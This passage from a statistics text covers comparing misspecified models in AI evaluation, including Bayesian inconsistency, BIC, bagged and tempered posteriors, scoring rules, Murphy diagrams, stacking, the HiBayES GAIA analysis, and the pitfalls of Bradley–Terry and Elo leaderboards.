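The theorem that the posterior eventually concentrates on the nearest candidate has technical conditions, and convergence can take a very large amount of data. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) constructs a simple regression problem in which standard Bayesian methods do badly. In one version, a fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is pure noise around zero. On tails, both are exactly zero. The candidates are polynomial curves of degree 0 to 50, each with the same amount of noise at every x. The best candidate is a flat line at zero, which is also the true average of y at every x.

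The points at zero lie exactly on the correct line, but after 100 data points the posterior average was a wiggly curve that predicted new values poorly. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed the points at zero, so that the noise was constant, the same method worked very well.

Their main experiment used up to 50 or 100 possible predictors, of which four mattered. Standard Bayes again did well when the model was correct. When half of the points were easy, it put its weight on models with far too many predictors and recovered only with very large samples. Recovery took longer with 100 than with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen infer from these simulations, without a proof, that standard Bayes might never recover if the number of possible predictors were unlimited.

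Their explanation is that Bayes' rule averages over many models, and an average can behave differently from every model in it. In the polynomial example, averaging many curves that all pass near zero at x = 0 gives predictions with little spread there and more elsewhere. This resembles the true pattern of noise, which no single candidate can represent. The average therefore gets a better log score than the flat line, even though its predictions of y are worse. That is fine for someone who only wants a good log score, but an evaluator who wants to know which features of a task affect an agent's performance would get the wrong answer.

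Grünwald and van Ommen describe their set-up as "evilly chosen" and say further study is needed to learn whether real data cause similar trouble. Still, a benchmark would have a similar structure if half its tasks were trivial and those tasks all gave the same result. An evaluator using it could refit her models without the trivial tasks and see whether the preferred model changes.

### The same problem in BIC

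Many analysts avoid marginal likelihoods by using the **Bayesian information criterion (BIC)**:

BIC = −2 · log(highest likelihood) + d · log n

Here d is the number of free parameters, and analysts choose the model with the lowest BIC. Half the difference in BIC between two models approximates their log Bayes factor, so the BIC difference also follows a random walk. For the 40% and 60% theories, d is zero and the approximation is exact. If an analyst converts BIC values into model probabilities, one of the two theories will again get a probability over 99% in 73% of data sets with 1,000 trials.

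The penalty for extra parameters doesn't solve this, because it grows more slowly than the standard deviation of the walk. If two distinct models are equally wrong and one has an extra parameter, the penalty contributes ½ · log n to the log odds, which is 3.5 at 1,000 trials and 6.9 at a million. With steps of the size in the route example, the standard deviation is 12.8 at 1,000 trials and 405 at a million.

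BIC also doesn't show how uncertain the choice is. In the galaxy example, it selected more bell curves as the sample grew, and so did AIC, a related criterion whose penalty doesn't depend on n. Grünwald and van Ommen report serious problems with AIC, BIC and cross-validation (scoring models on data held back from the fitting) in their regression example.

### Resampling the comparison

The most direct way to check whether a posterior probability is stable is to recalculate it on resampled data, as Oelrich and colleagues did with the economic models. The evaluator draws a new data set of the same size from her data, with replacement, recalculates the probabilities, and repeats this many times. In the running example she should draw whole prompts, each with all ten of its runs, for the same reason that she clusters her error bars. If different models win decisively in different resamples, she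 should not report any of them as the winner. This can take a lot of computing when each fit is slow.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, propose reporting the average probability over the resamples, which they call the **bagged posterior**. About 100 resamples were enough in their applications. For the agent with 506 quick choices in 1,000, the 60% theory has an ordinary posterior probability of 99.2% and a bagged one of about 65%.

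Full-size resamples only partly stabilise the result. Huggins and Miller prove that, as the data set grows, the bagged probability of either of two equally wrong, distinct models becomes equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It approaches one half if the resamples are much smaller than the data set, though not too small. For n observations, their default resample size is n^0.95, or n^0.75 when data are plentiful and there is strong evidence of misspecification. With 1,000 trials, these sizes are about 700 and 180, and would give the 60% theory bagged probabilities of about 62% and 56%, respectively.

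Bagging makes strong support rarer for the better theory as well as the worse one. In the comparison of 42% with 60% at 1,000 trials, bagging with full-size resamples would reduce the share of data sets in which the worse theory gets over 99% from 14.8% to about 0.1%. The better theory's share would fall from 59% to about 4%. That seems worthwhile when a wrong choice would have serious consequences, but an evaluator who has to choose between the two theories would need more trials. The bagged probabilities also still add up to one, so they don't show that both theories are wrong.

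Choi and colleagues put an error bar on the difference in fit. They treat each model's log-likelihoods for the individual observations as data and estimate their average. The difference between two models' averages estimates the difference between their KL divergences, whether or not either model is true. For the 42% and 60% models, the expected difference after 1,000 trials is 0.0074 per trial with a standard error of 0.0115, so an evaluator would usually conclude that she can't yet tell them apart. They then select the simplest model whose fit is within a set tolerance of the best. The analyst has to choose the tolerance, and Choi and colleagues recommend trying several.

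### Tempering the likelihood

Another remedy is to make Bayes' rule learn more slowly by raising the likelihood to a power w between 0 and 1:

tempered posterior ∝ prior · likelihood^w

This treats n observations as if there were only w · n of them. In the running example, w = 0.43 would raise the posterior standard deviation of the average rate from 1.16 points to the correct 1.76.

Choosing w is difficult. Jewson lists several methods, including matching the spread of bootstrap estimates and aiming for intervals with the right coverage. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes sets w by how well the tempered posterior predicts each new observation from the earlier ones. In the polynomial example, it set w to about 0.4 and performed far better than standard Bayes. It did slightly worse than standard Bayes when the model was correct.

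A fixed w delays the problem with distinct, equally wrong models but doesn't prevent it. With w = 0.1, the log odds between the 40% and 60% theories move in steps of 0.04 instead of 0.4, and the evaluator will see a probability of over 99% about as often after 100,000 trials as she would after 1,000 with w = 1. If w falls in proportion to 1/n, the total weight of evidence stays bounded, but then no amount of data can make her nearly certain of a true theory.

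*Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening* (2015) derives a tempered likelihood from a different starting point. It conditions on the observed data being close to data from the model, rather than coming from the model exactly. When closeness means a small relative entropy (KL divergence), the result is approximately a likelihood raised to a fractional power. The main disadvantage is that the posterior may be too spread out, for example if the model is less wrong than expected.

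A single power may also suit one part of the data but not another. In one test, *Robust Model Selection for Discovery of Latent Mechanistic Processes* (2026) fits symmetrical bell curves to two lopsided clusters of data. BIC selects far more than two clusters. The coarsened posterior performs well when the clusters are equally lopsided, but when they are not, it splits the more lopsided one into several. Similarly, Jewson notes that one value of w cannot in general correct the uncertainty of every parameter in a model.

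### Putting the candidates in a continuous family

The simplest remedy is to estimate how often the agent chooses the quick route, rather than choose between the two theories. If the evaluator lets the rate take any value from 0 to 100%, 506 quick choices in 1,000 give an estimate of 50.6%, with a 95% interval from 47.5% to 53.7% that excludes both theories. Oelrich and colleagues' variance formula helps to explain why such an expansion is more stable, since every model in a continuous family has close neighbours that make almost the same predictions.

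When the candidates have different forms, an analyst can join them in a mixture. *Testing hypotheses via a mixture estimation model* (2014) replaces the choice between two models with the estimation of a weight α:

α · m₁(y | θ₁) + (1 − α) · m₂(y | θ₂)

For the agent's routes, with the 40% theory as m₁, the rate is 0.6 − 0.2α. The 506 quick choices give a weight α of 0.47, with an interval from about 0.31 to 0.63. As the number of trials increases, the weight settles at 0.5 rather than jumping to 0 or 1. *The expected demise of the Bayes factor* (2015) presents the weight as a measure of how close the data are to each model, and adds that the analyst no longer has to invent prior probabilities for the models. The method also avoids computing marginal likelihoods, which are often hard to calculate. A later restatement, *50 shades of Bayesian testing of hypotheses* (2022), explains that the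 method also allows some improper priors (priors that don't add up to a finite total), provided the two models share parameters with a common meaning.

The mixture works here because the truth lies between the two theories. If the agent took the quick route 70% of the time, the weight on the 40% theory would go to zero and leave the evaluator with the 60% theory, which is still wrong. She would have to check how well the mixture fits, as she would with any other model.

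She also has to decide whether to mix the candidates run by run or prompt by prompt. Suppose her candidates for the shortcut data are constant rates of 2% and 30%. If she mixes them run by run with equal weights, every run has a 16% chance of a shortcut, which is the constant-rate model that failed the overdispersion check. If she mixes them prompt by prompt, so that all ten runs on a prompt share one rate, the family contains the true distribution.

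## Comparing wrong models by how well they predict

An evaluator who doesn't expect any of her candidate models to be true can still compare how well they predict new behaviour. This comparison makes sense in the M-open setting, where a model's posterior probability does not, because a false model can predict well. She fits each model to part of her data and scores its predictions on the rest.

### Scores for held-out results

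Suppose a model gives a probability q to a shortcut on a run that the evaluator kept out of the fitting. The two usual scores, both written here so that lower is better, are:

- **Log score:** −log q if the agent takes the shortcut, and −log(1 − q) if it doesn't.
- **Brier score:** (1 − q)² if the agent takes the shortcut, and q² if it doesn't.

A prediction that a shortcut has a 16% chance gets a log score of 1.83 nats if the shortcut happens and 0.17 nats if it doesn't. Nats are the units of log scores that use natural logarithms. The prediction's Brier scores are 0.71 and 0.03. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability.

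Holding back a large part of the data is wasteful when runs are expensive. In **leave-one-out** comparison, the evaluator removes one unit, fits the model to everything else and scores its prediction of that unit. She repeats this for every unit and adds up the scores. To compare two models, she takes the difference between their scores on each of the N units:

standard error of the total difference = √N · (standard deviation of the differences)

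This is only approximate, because the fits share nearly all of their data and the differences are therefore not quite independent.

### The unit to leave out

A "unit" could be a single run, a prompt with all its runs, or a whole family of prompts. The table compares three models of the running example: the constant rate, the Beta curve that matches the mean and variance of the prompts' rates, and a model that estimates each prompt's rate separately from a uniform prior. The figures are expected log scores per run, with small errors in the fitted averages ignored.

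| Model | New run on a tested prompt | First run on a new prompt | First run in a new family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 0.440 | **0.440** | 0.781 |
| Separate rates | 0.405 | 0.693 | **0.693** |
| Beta curve | **0.390** | **0.440** | 0.781 |

The nine other runs on a tested prompt help predict a new run on that prompt, but the constant-rate model does not use them. Over 1,000 runs, the Beta curve predicts better than the constant-rate model by about 50 nats, with a standard error, clustered by prompt, of about 10.

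A new prompt has no earlier runs, so the constant rate and the Beta curve tie, both predicting 16%. The separate-rates model predicts 50% because it estimates each prompt's rate from that prompt's runs alone. An evaluator who tested the models by holding out single runs would prefer separate rates to the constant rate, and would then get much worse forecasts for prompts that customers write.

The last column assumes that the low-rate and high-rate prompts belong to two different families, such as office tasks and coding tasks, and that the evaluator leaves out one family at a time. The constant rate and the Beta curve predict 2% for the family whose true rate is 30%, and 30% for the family whose true rate is 2%. The separate-rates model scores best only because it predicts 50% for anything new. None of the three is useful for predicting a new family, and two families are too few to estimate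 how much families differ.

### AIC and Takeuchi's correction

Refitting a model hundreds of times can take a lot of computing. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) instead estimates predictive performance from a single fit:

AIC = −2 · log(highest likelihood) + 2d

A model with d free parameters fits its own data better than it will fit new data, and the penalty of 2d corrects for this. The usual derivation assumes that the model contains the truth. Kei Takeuchi removed this assumption in 1976. In the notation of the sandwich formula, where V is the curvature and J the variation in slope, his criterion is

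TIC = −2 · log(highest likelihood) + 2 · trace(J · V⁻¹)

The trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the model is true, J equals V, so the trace is d and the result is AIC again. *Information criteria for non-normalized models* (2019) shows this in its review of the derivation.

In the running example, J is 2.31 times V when the unit is a prompt with its ten runs, so the constant-rate model's penalty is 4.6 under Takeuchi's criterion, compared with 2 under AIC. Suppose an earlier version of the agent took the shortcut in 14% of runs, and the evaluator has to choose between keeping that figure as her forecast and replacing it with the new estimate of 16%. The new estimate lowers −2 · log(likelihood) by 3.2. This is more than AIC's penalty but less than Takeuchi's, so AIC favours the new estimate and Takeuchi's criterion favours the old figure. Takeuchi's criterion is the better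 guide here because it allows for the clustering of runs within prompts.

Takeuchi's criterion is equivalent to cross-validation for large samples and the log score, according to *On Statistical Efficiency in Learning* (2020). But the evaluator has to estimate its trace term from data, and the estimate is often noisy. *Combining predictions from linear models when training and test inputs differ* (2014) defends AIC for this reason. The difference in fit between a good and a bad model grows with the sample size while the penalties do not, so AIC still rejects bad models even when its penalty is somewhat wrong.

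The same article points out that both criteria rest on the unstated assumption that new inputs will resemble the old ones. An evaluator therefore can't use either to judge how a model will do on a new family of tasks.

### When two scores disagree

The log score and the Brier score can prefer different models. Suppose an AI system faces two equally common situations, and its true refusal rates are 50% in one and 99% in the other. Model A predicts 50% and 90%, and model B predicts 40% and 99%. If the true rate is p and the forecast is q, the expected score is worse than that of a perfect forecast by

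- **Brier score:** (q − p)²
- **Log score:** p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log[(1 − p)/(1 − q)], which is the KL divergence

For model A in the 99% situation, the Brier excess is 0.09² = 0.0081. The log excess is 0.99 · log(0.99/0.90) + 0.01 · log(0.01/0.10) = 0.0944 − 0.0230 = 0.0713.

| | True rate 50% | True rate 99% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier excess, model A | 0 | 0.0081 | **0.0041** |
| Brier excess, model B | 0.0100 | 0 | 0.0050 |
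| Log excess, model A | 0 | 0.0713 | 0.0357 |
| Log excess, model B | 0.0204 | 0 | **0.0102** |

Model A has the better Brier score and model B has the better log score. The Brier score depends only on the gap between forecast and truth, which is 9 points for A and 10 for B. The log score also depends on where the gap lies between 0% and 100%. Model A forecasts a 10% chance of a harmful answer when the true chance is 1%, and the log score penalises this tenfold error heavily.

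A model that predicted 50% and 99% would have an excess of zero on both scores and every other proper score. The choice of score therefore matters here only because both models are wrong. More data would not make the two scores agree.

Scores can also disagree because samples are small or because the forecasts use different information, two reasons that *Evaluating Range Value at Risk Forecasts* (2019) lists alongside misspecification. For example, one model might use only whether a prompt mentions a deadline, and another only whether the task involves a web browser. Even if each gives the correct rate for the feature it uses, scores might rank the two models differently. But if both forecasts are correct given their information, and one uses everything the other does and more, the one with more information does better under every proper score. *Elicitability and Identifiability of Systemic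 Risk Measures* (2019) attributes this result to Hajo Holzmann and Matthias Eulert.

### Murphy diagrams

In *Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015), Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues developed a way to check whether a ranking holds under every proper score. For yes-or-no events, they used the known result that every proper score is a weighted average of simple scores, each tied to a decision threshold θ between 0 and 1.

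Suppose an operator runs the AI system without an extra safety filter whenever its predicted refusal rate is above θ. The elementary score for that threshold is

- θ if the operator leaves the filter off and the system complies with a harmful request
- 1 − θ if the operator uses the filter and the system would have refused anyway
- 0 otherwise

A threshold of 95% suits an operator for whom a harmful answer is 19 times as bad as an unnecessary filter. A **Murphy diagram** plots each model's average elementary score against the threshold θ. If one model's curve is never above another's, that model is at least as good under every proper score, and Ehm and colleagues say that it dominates the other.

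In the refusal example, a wrong forecast leads to a worse decision only when the threshold θ lies between the forecast and the true rate. Model A's excess is therefore zero except at thresholds from 90% to 99%, and model B's is zero except from 40% to 50%. Neither dominates, and at most thresholds the choice makes no difference. An operator with a threshold of 95% should use B, since A would lead her to add a filter she doesn't need, but one with a threshold of 45% should use A.

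The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, while the log score weights them by 1/(θ(1 − θ)). This weight is about five times as large at 95% as at 45%, which is why B does better on the log score.

With real data, an evaluator only has to compare the curves at a finite number of thresholds, which are the models' forecasts and the points just below them. When Ehm and colleagues tried this on artificial data for ten forecasters who each gave probabilities for 21 events, one forecaster dominated the other in only three of the 45 pairs. But in their comparison of US recession forecasts over 186 quarters, a survey of professional forecasters scored better than a simple statistical model at every threshold. The 95% confidence bands for the difference excluded zero only at low thresholds.

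*Murphy Diagrams* (2017) acknowledges that an inconclusive diagram does not help someone who has to choose a method. The economist Andrew Patton recommends announcing a single score in advance. That seems right when the evaluator knows the decision and how bad each kind of error would be, because she can choose a score that gives weight to the thresholds that matter. When many people will use the forecasts for different decisions, as is common with published evaluations, the whole diagram is more informative.

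### Axioms for scoring models of behaviour

Behavioural game theorists build simple models of how people choose in strategic situations, but they have long scored these models with different loss functions without agreeing on one. In *How to Evaluate Behavioral Models*, d'Eon, Greenwood and colleagues (2023) tried to settle which to use by listing the properties any reasonable loss function should have. They consider a setting where people choose from a finite list of options and researchers observe many independent decisions.

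| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Sample Pareto-alignment | If one prediction is at least as close as another to the observed share of every choice, and closer for some, it gets a lower loss |
| Distributional Pareto-alignment | The same for the true probabilities, on average over possible data sets |
| Empirical distribution sufficiency | The loss depends on the observed shares, not on the number or order of observations |
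| Counterfactual Pareto-regularity | If the prediction stays the same and the observed shares move closer to it, the loss falls |
| Zero minimum | A prediction that matches the observed shares exactly has a loss of zero |

The two alignment axioms require more than propriety, which only requires the correct prediction to rank first. When every model on the list is wrong, propriety doesn't guarantee a sensible order among them.

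Most of the usual losses break at least one axiom:

- **Error rate** rewards exaggeration. If 6 of 10 players defect, a prediction that everyone defects has an error rate of 0.40, and a prediction of 60% has 0.48.
- **Mean absolute error** can favour a wrong prediction on average. If the true rate of defection is two-thirds and there will be 10 observations, a forecast of 70% has a lower expected loss than the truth.
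- **Negative log-likelihood** doubles when the researcher collects twice as many observations with the same shares.
- **The Brier score and the average log score** can improve when the prediction gets worse. For a prediction of 60%, d'Eon and colleagues' version of the Brier score, which sums over both choices, is 0.48 if 60% of players defect and 0.36 if 90% do.
- **KL divergence** is infinite whenever someone makes a choice to which the model gave zero probability, so it can't distinguish a nearly perfect prediction from a terrible one if both contain the same mistaken zero.

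The squared error between predicted and observed shares satisfies all five axioms, and d'Eon and colleagues recommend it. It is one of the "diagonal bounded Bregman divergences", all of which satisfy the axioms. Each adds up a separate penalty for each choice, calculated from a convex function whose slope stays finite.

d'Eon and colleagues accept scoring rules such as the Brier score for training models, but object to using them to report how good a model is. The objection does not apply to ranking models, because on any one data set the Brier score and the squared error differ by an amount that depends only on the data. The difference between two models is therefore the same under both, and an evaluator would choose the same model with either.

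The case against the log score is easier to dispute. Suppose an agent deletes a user's files in 1% of runs, and one model predicts 0% while another predicts 2%. Both models have the same expected squared error, but the log score gives the first an infinite loss as soon as one deletion occurs. An evaluator who worries about rare disasters may want that penalty.

The axioms also don't determine whether model A or model B from the refusal example is better, since each is better in one of the two situations. A has the lower squared error. But B has the lower KL divergence when 0.001 is added to every probability (0.010, against 0.035 for A), and this measure also belongs to d'Eon and colleagues' family. An evaluator therefore still has to decide how much errors near 0% and 100% matter.

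A loss of zero is also an imperfect reference point, because observed shares vary by chance and even the true model has a positive expected loss. If the true rate is 60%, the true model's expected squared error is 0.048 with 10 observations and 0.0005 with 1,000. Someone comparing losses across experiments of different sizes could mistake this noise for a worse model. d'Eon and colleagues call the zero minimum their most subjective axiom. They also note that their interpretability axioms, the last three in the table, matter little when researchers can observe each situation only once.

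### Stacking

The evaluator doesn't have to pick one model. She can combine their predictions with weights, and **stacking** chooses the weights that would have given the best leave-one-out score:

maximise Σᵢ log[ Σ_k w_k · p(yᵢ | all data except yᵢ, M_k) ]

The weights w_k cannot be negative and must add up to one. Statisticians first used stacking to combine single-number predictions. In *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017), Yao, Vehtari and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions and to any proper scoring rule. They describe Bayesian model averaging, which weights models by their posterior probabilities, as flawed in the M-open setting, and recommend stacking based on simulations and real examples. *A Cheat Sheet for Bayesian Prediction* (2023) also cites evidence that stacking can be more robust than Bayesian averaging, possibly because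 it uses cross-validation.

Bayesian averaging and stacking give different predictions for the agent that took the quick route in 506 of 1,000 trials. The posterior probability of the 60% theory was 99.2%, so a Bayesian average of the two theories predicts that the agent will take the quick route almost 60% of the time. Stacking gives the two theories the same nearly equal weights as the mixture model did, so it predicts 50.6%.

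These weights describe a useful mixture of the models' predictions. They are not probabilities that the models are true, since both are false. The weights also depend on the score. With unlimited data on the refusal example, stacking gives model A a weight of 0.55 under the Brier score but only 0.08 under the log score. Stacking may also give almost no weight to a good model if another candidate already supplies its predictions, so a weight near zero doesn't show that a model is bad.

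In the refusal example, Brier stacking reduces the average excess from 0.0041 for model A alone to 0.0022. The excess doesn't reach zero because A is exactly right in one situation and B in the other, but the same weights apply to both situations. More generally, Yoo (2018), in *Discussion on Using Stacking to Average Bayesian Predictive Distributions*, observes that a weighted sum of predictions can't reproduce a truth that arises in some other way, such as by adding two random quantities.

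### HiBayES, an applied comparison

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has published software for this kind of analysis. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) demonstrate it in *HiBayES* on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents. They tested four AI systems on 165 tasks. They ran o1 and o3-mini at several levels of reasoning effort, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview only without extra reasoning. They made about ten attempts per task in each set-up, for a total of 11,650 results.

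On most tasks, a system either succeeded every time or failed every time. Luettgau and colleagues compared three models of these results:

| Model | Effect of reasoning effort | Extra variation in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-Binomial | Yes | Yes |
| Binomial | Yes | No |
| Null | No | No |

All three equations include terms for the system, the difficulty level and the task. The Beta-Binomial model also lets success rates vary around the value these terms predict, much as the Beta curve does in the running example. Luettgau and colleagues scored the models by WAIC, a Bayesian relative of AIC that estimates predictive accuracy on new data. They treat it as equivalent to cross-validation.

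The Beta-Binomial model did best. Luettgau and colleagues recommend it for tests of agents, and the pattern of all-or-nothing results makes this recommendation convincing. They also take the comparison as evidence that reasoning effort affects performance. This conclusion needs more support, because the Beta-Binomial model differs from the null model both in including reasoning effort and in allowing for extra variation. It might have done better only because of the extra variation. Comparing it with a fourth model, a Beta-Binomial without reasoning effort, would isolate the effect of effort.

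The estimated effect provides some separate evidence. It was positive for o3-mini at every difficulty level, and for o1 on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones. Because the statistical models have a term for each task, the comparison mainly measures how well they predict further results on these 165 tasks. An evaluator who wants to predict performance on new tasks should refit the models with whole tasks left out and compare their predictions for those tasks.

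### Good predictions and the names of parameters

The model that best predicts held-out results may still have parameters that don't measure what their names suggest. Luettgau and colleagues' best model includes an "effect of reasoning" for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5-preview, and the intervals for both include zero. These systems never ran at a higher level of effort, so the data contain no evidence of what more reasoning would do for them, and the estimates depend on the prior, which is centred on zero. Luettgau and colleagues mention that effort didn't vary for these systems, but a reader who saw only the estimates might conclude that reasoning doesn't help them.

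Stable estimates don't solve this problem. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* reports that the estimated effect of reasoning was four times less sensitive to the amount of data with models of this kind than with resampling of whole clusters. This helps evaluators who can do only a few runs. But a prior can make an estimate stable by pulling it towards the same value every time, even if that value is wrong.

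In the running example, held-out data can't show whether the 30% rate measures deliberate rule-breaking or misread instructions, because both explanations predict the same results on new prompts of the same sort. To learn more, the evaluator would have to change the prompts, for example by stating the rule more clearly in the high-rate half. If the rate then fell to about 2%, that would favour misreading, although a clearer rule might also deter an agent that had understood the original one.

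## Ranking AI systems with a single score

Leaderboards rank AI systems by a fitted parameter, usually labelled "skill", "ability" or "rating". The order may be right even if the statistical model used to fit it is wrong, because putting systems in the right order requires much less than estimating probabilities accurately. But the order may also depend on which systems happened to be compared with each other, or on a handful of votes.

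### Bradley–Terry scores and Elo ratings

Preference leaderboards show a user two systems' answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. To turn the votes into a ranking, many of them use a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system i a score θᵢ and assumes

P(i beats j) = logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ)

This is the item response curve with a discrimination of 1 and the opponent's score in place of the task's difficulty. As before, only differences between scores matter, so the analyst fixes one score.

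Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess, estimate the same scores one game at a time:

new score = old score + η · (result − predicted chance of winning)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and η sets the size of the step. The opponent's score moves equally far in the other direction. Published ratings usually multiply the scores by about 174, so a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Recent games count for more than old ones, and the ratings change if the same games arrive in a different order. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025) explains that several studies of language models therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model to all comparisons at once. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code released by the Arena leaderboard (formerly Chatbot Arena), does the same.

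Both families of model make strong assumptions:

| Assumption | Bradley–Terry | Item response model |
|---|---|---|
| One dimension | One score covers every prompt, voter and opponent | One ability covers every task |
| Fixed order | The higher-scoring system does better against every opponent | The abler system does better on every task, if all discriminations are positive |
| Stable strength | The score is the same for every vote | The ability is the same throughout the test |

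The Bradley–Terry model also determines how large each advantage must be. If A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, the odds of A beating C are 7/3 × 7/3, or about 5.4 to 1, so A must beat C about 84% of the time.

The conditions on a live leaderboard keep changing. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company began in May 2026 to count votes from comparisons inserted into ordinary chats. The prompts in these comparisons were longer and harder, and more of them involved coding. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and systems had an advantage if they came from the same company as the system that had been answering in the chat. Arena added a term for each bias to the statistical model it fits to the votes. Such terms can correct for an average bias, but not for a change in the abilities that the prompts test.

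In July, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes cast from 1 July onwards. It gave no reason, but a cut-off like this would make sense if a system had changed while keeping its name.

### A cycle of three systems

A can beat B, B beat C and C beat A even when every user's preferences are consistent. If a third of users rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B, then two-thirds of users prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

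An evaluator has 800 comparisons of A with B and 100 of each other pair, and the results match the true rates exactly. A has 560 + 30 = 590 wins, B has 240 + 70 = 310, and C has 70 + 30 = 100. Write wᵢⱼ for the number of times i beat j. The log-likelihood is

log L = Σ wᵢⱼ · log logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ)

summed over all ordered pairs. Setting its slope with respect to each score to zero gives one equation per system:

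Σⱼ nᵢⱼ · logistic(θᵢ − θⱼ) = total wins of i

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of comparisons between i and j. The fitted model must therefore predict each system's actual number of wins:

- **A:** 800 · logistic(θ_A − θ_B) + 100 · logistic(θ_A − θ_C) = 590
- **B:** 800 · logistic(θ_B − θ_A) + 100 · logistic(θ_B − θ_C) = 310
- **C:** 100 · logistic(θ_C − θ_A) + 100 · logistic(θ_C − θ_B) = 100

C's equation holds only if its two probabilities add up to 1, which puts its score exactly halfway between the other two. Set C's score to 0, A's to s and B's to −s. A's equation becomes

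800 · logistic(2s) + 100 · logistic(s) = 590

and its solution is s ≈ 0.342.

| Comparison | True rate | Fitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 70% | 66% |
| B beats C | 70% | 42% |
| A beats C | 30% | 58% |

The model ranks A first, then C, then B. A ranks above C, even though it usually loses to C, because most of A's comparisons were against B. The usual error bar does not reveal this problem, since A's lead over C is 0.34 with a standard error of 0.15, which gives a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.63 that excludes zero.

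If the evaluator moves the 800 comparisons to the pair C–A, the same calculation ranks C first and B second, and A drops from first to last, although its chances of beating each opponent have not changed. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, all three systems tie.

Checking the fitted model's predictive score would not have exposed the problem either. Over the evaluator's original mix of comparisons, the model's average log score is 0.646, better than the 0.693 of a coin toss. It does worse than a coin toss on two of the three pairs, but those make up only a fifth of the data.

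Cycles also occur when an AI system does the judging. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) attributes them partly to the judge's bias towards answers in one position and partly to its inconsistent reasoning. Many automatic evaluations compare every system with one fixed baseline, and a cycle makes their rankings depend on which baseline the evaluator picks. In the example, C looks best against baseline A, A looks best against baseline B, and B looks best against baseline C.

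### Systems that never meet

Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) proved in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* that if the pairing is random and doesn't depend on the opponent, the Bradley–Terry order is the same as the order by average win rate, whatever the true win probabilities are. The average win rate against a stated mix of opponents is defined without any model, so an evaluator with a balanced design gets a meaningful ranking even when the Bradley–Terry model is false.

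It may still not be the ranking she wants. Suppose A beats both B and C 51% of the time, and B beats C 99% of the time. If every pair is compared equally often, B ranks first even though A wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, because B's average win rate is 74% and A's is 51%.

With unbalanced pairing, even a very large gap can be wrong. Tang and colleagues construct five players with a clear order, in which a stronger player does at least as well as a weaker one against every opponent. Only four of the ten possible pairs play each other:

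| Pair | First player's true win rate |
|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 99% |
| 2 and 4 | 70% |
| 3 and 5 | 99% |
| 4 and 5 | 51% |

Players 2 and 3 never play each other. Player 3 gets a high score for almost always beating player 5, and player 2 gets a modest one for usually beating player 4, who is rated about as low as player 5. With unlimited data, player 3 ends up 3.7 units above player 2, which implies that player 3 would win 98% of games between them. The true figure is 40%.

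In a simulation with 10,000 games, the 90% bootstrap intervals were 0.72 to 1.17 for player 2 and 4.18 to 4.68 for player 3. Arena reports a "rank spread" for each system, which is the range of ranks consistent with its interval and those of the other systems. By that rule, players 2 and 3 would not count as tied, because their intervals do not overlap.

A check of absolute fit can't catch this error, because five scores have four free differences, just enough to reproduce the win rates of four pairs exactly. The check can reveal a misfit only when the comparisons form a loop, as in the cyclic example, where two of the fitted rates miss the observed ones by 28 percentage points.

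### Elo on real games

Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on eight sets of results, including tennis, chess, StarCraft and 1.49 million Chatbot Arena votes on 129 language models. For most of these data sets, they split the games at random, estimated scores from one half, and added those scores as extra predictors to the model of the other half. The extra predictors would not help if the Bradley–Terry model were true, but they did help, and Tang and colleagues rejected the model on all eight data sets.

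For the language-model votes, this version of the test did not reject the model. Tang and colleagues then used predictors designed to detect cycles and got a p-value of 0.001. A test based on each system's running Elo rating rejected the model much more strongly.

They also found that strength and pairing change over time in these games. In the language-model votes, the scores of paired systems had a correlation of 0.37, so strong systems met each other more often than they would under random pairing. The theorem about balanced designs therefore doesn't apply to these votes.

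Nevertheless Elo predicted the next result well. Tang and colleagues compared it with Elo2k, a version that gives each player several numbers and can represent cycles, and with a method that estimates a separate win rate for every pair. The table shows the average log score for four of the data sets (lower is better):

| Data | Games per player | Elo | Elo2k | Separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
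| StarCraft | 39 | **0.571** | 0.583 | 0.675 |
| Tennis | 53 | **0.624** | 0.637 | 0.682 |
| Hearthstone card decks | 4,626 | 0.690 | **0.685** | **0.685** |
| Language-model votes | 23,157 | **0.661** | **0.661** | 0.662 |

Elo2k slightly beat plain Elo on chess and Go, although TrueSkill, another system with a single skill score, beat both.

Tang and colleagues explain the pattern by splitting the total loss into two parts. One is the error that remains with the best possible parameters, which is larger for a simpler model. The other, called regret, is the extra error from having to learn the parameters along the way. For Elo with N players and T games, the regret per game is at most proportional to √(N/T), even if the model is false and the players' strengths change. The StarCraft data contain 427,000 games but 243 million possible pairs of players, so a method that estimates each pair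 separately has almost no data to work with. In simulations with false but orderly models, Elo did best when each player had few games, and the richer methods could do better when players had many.

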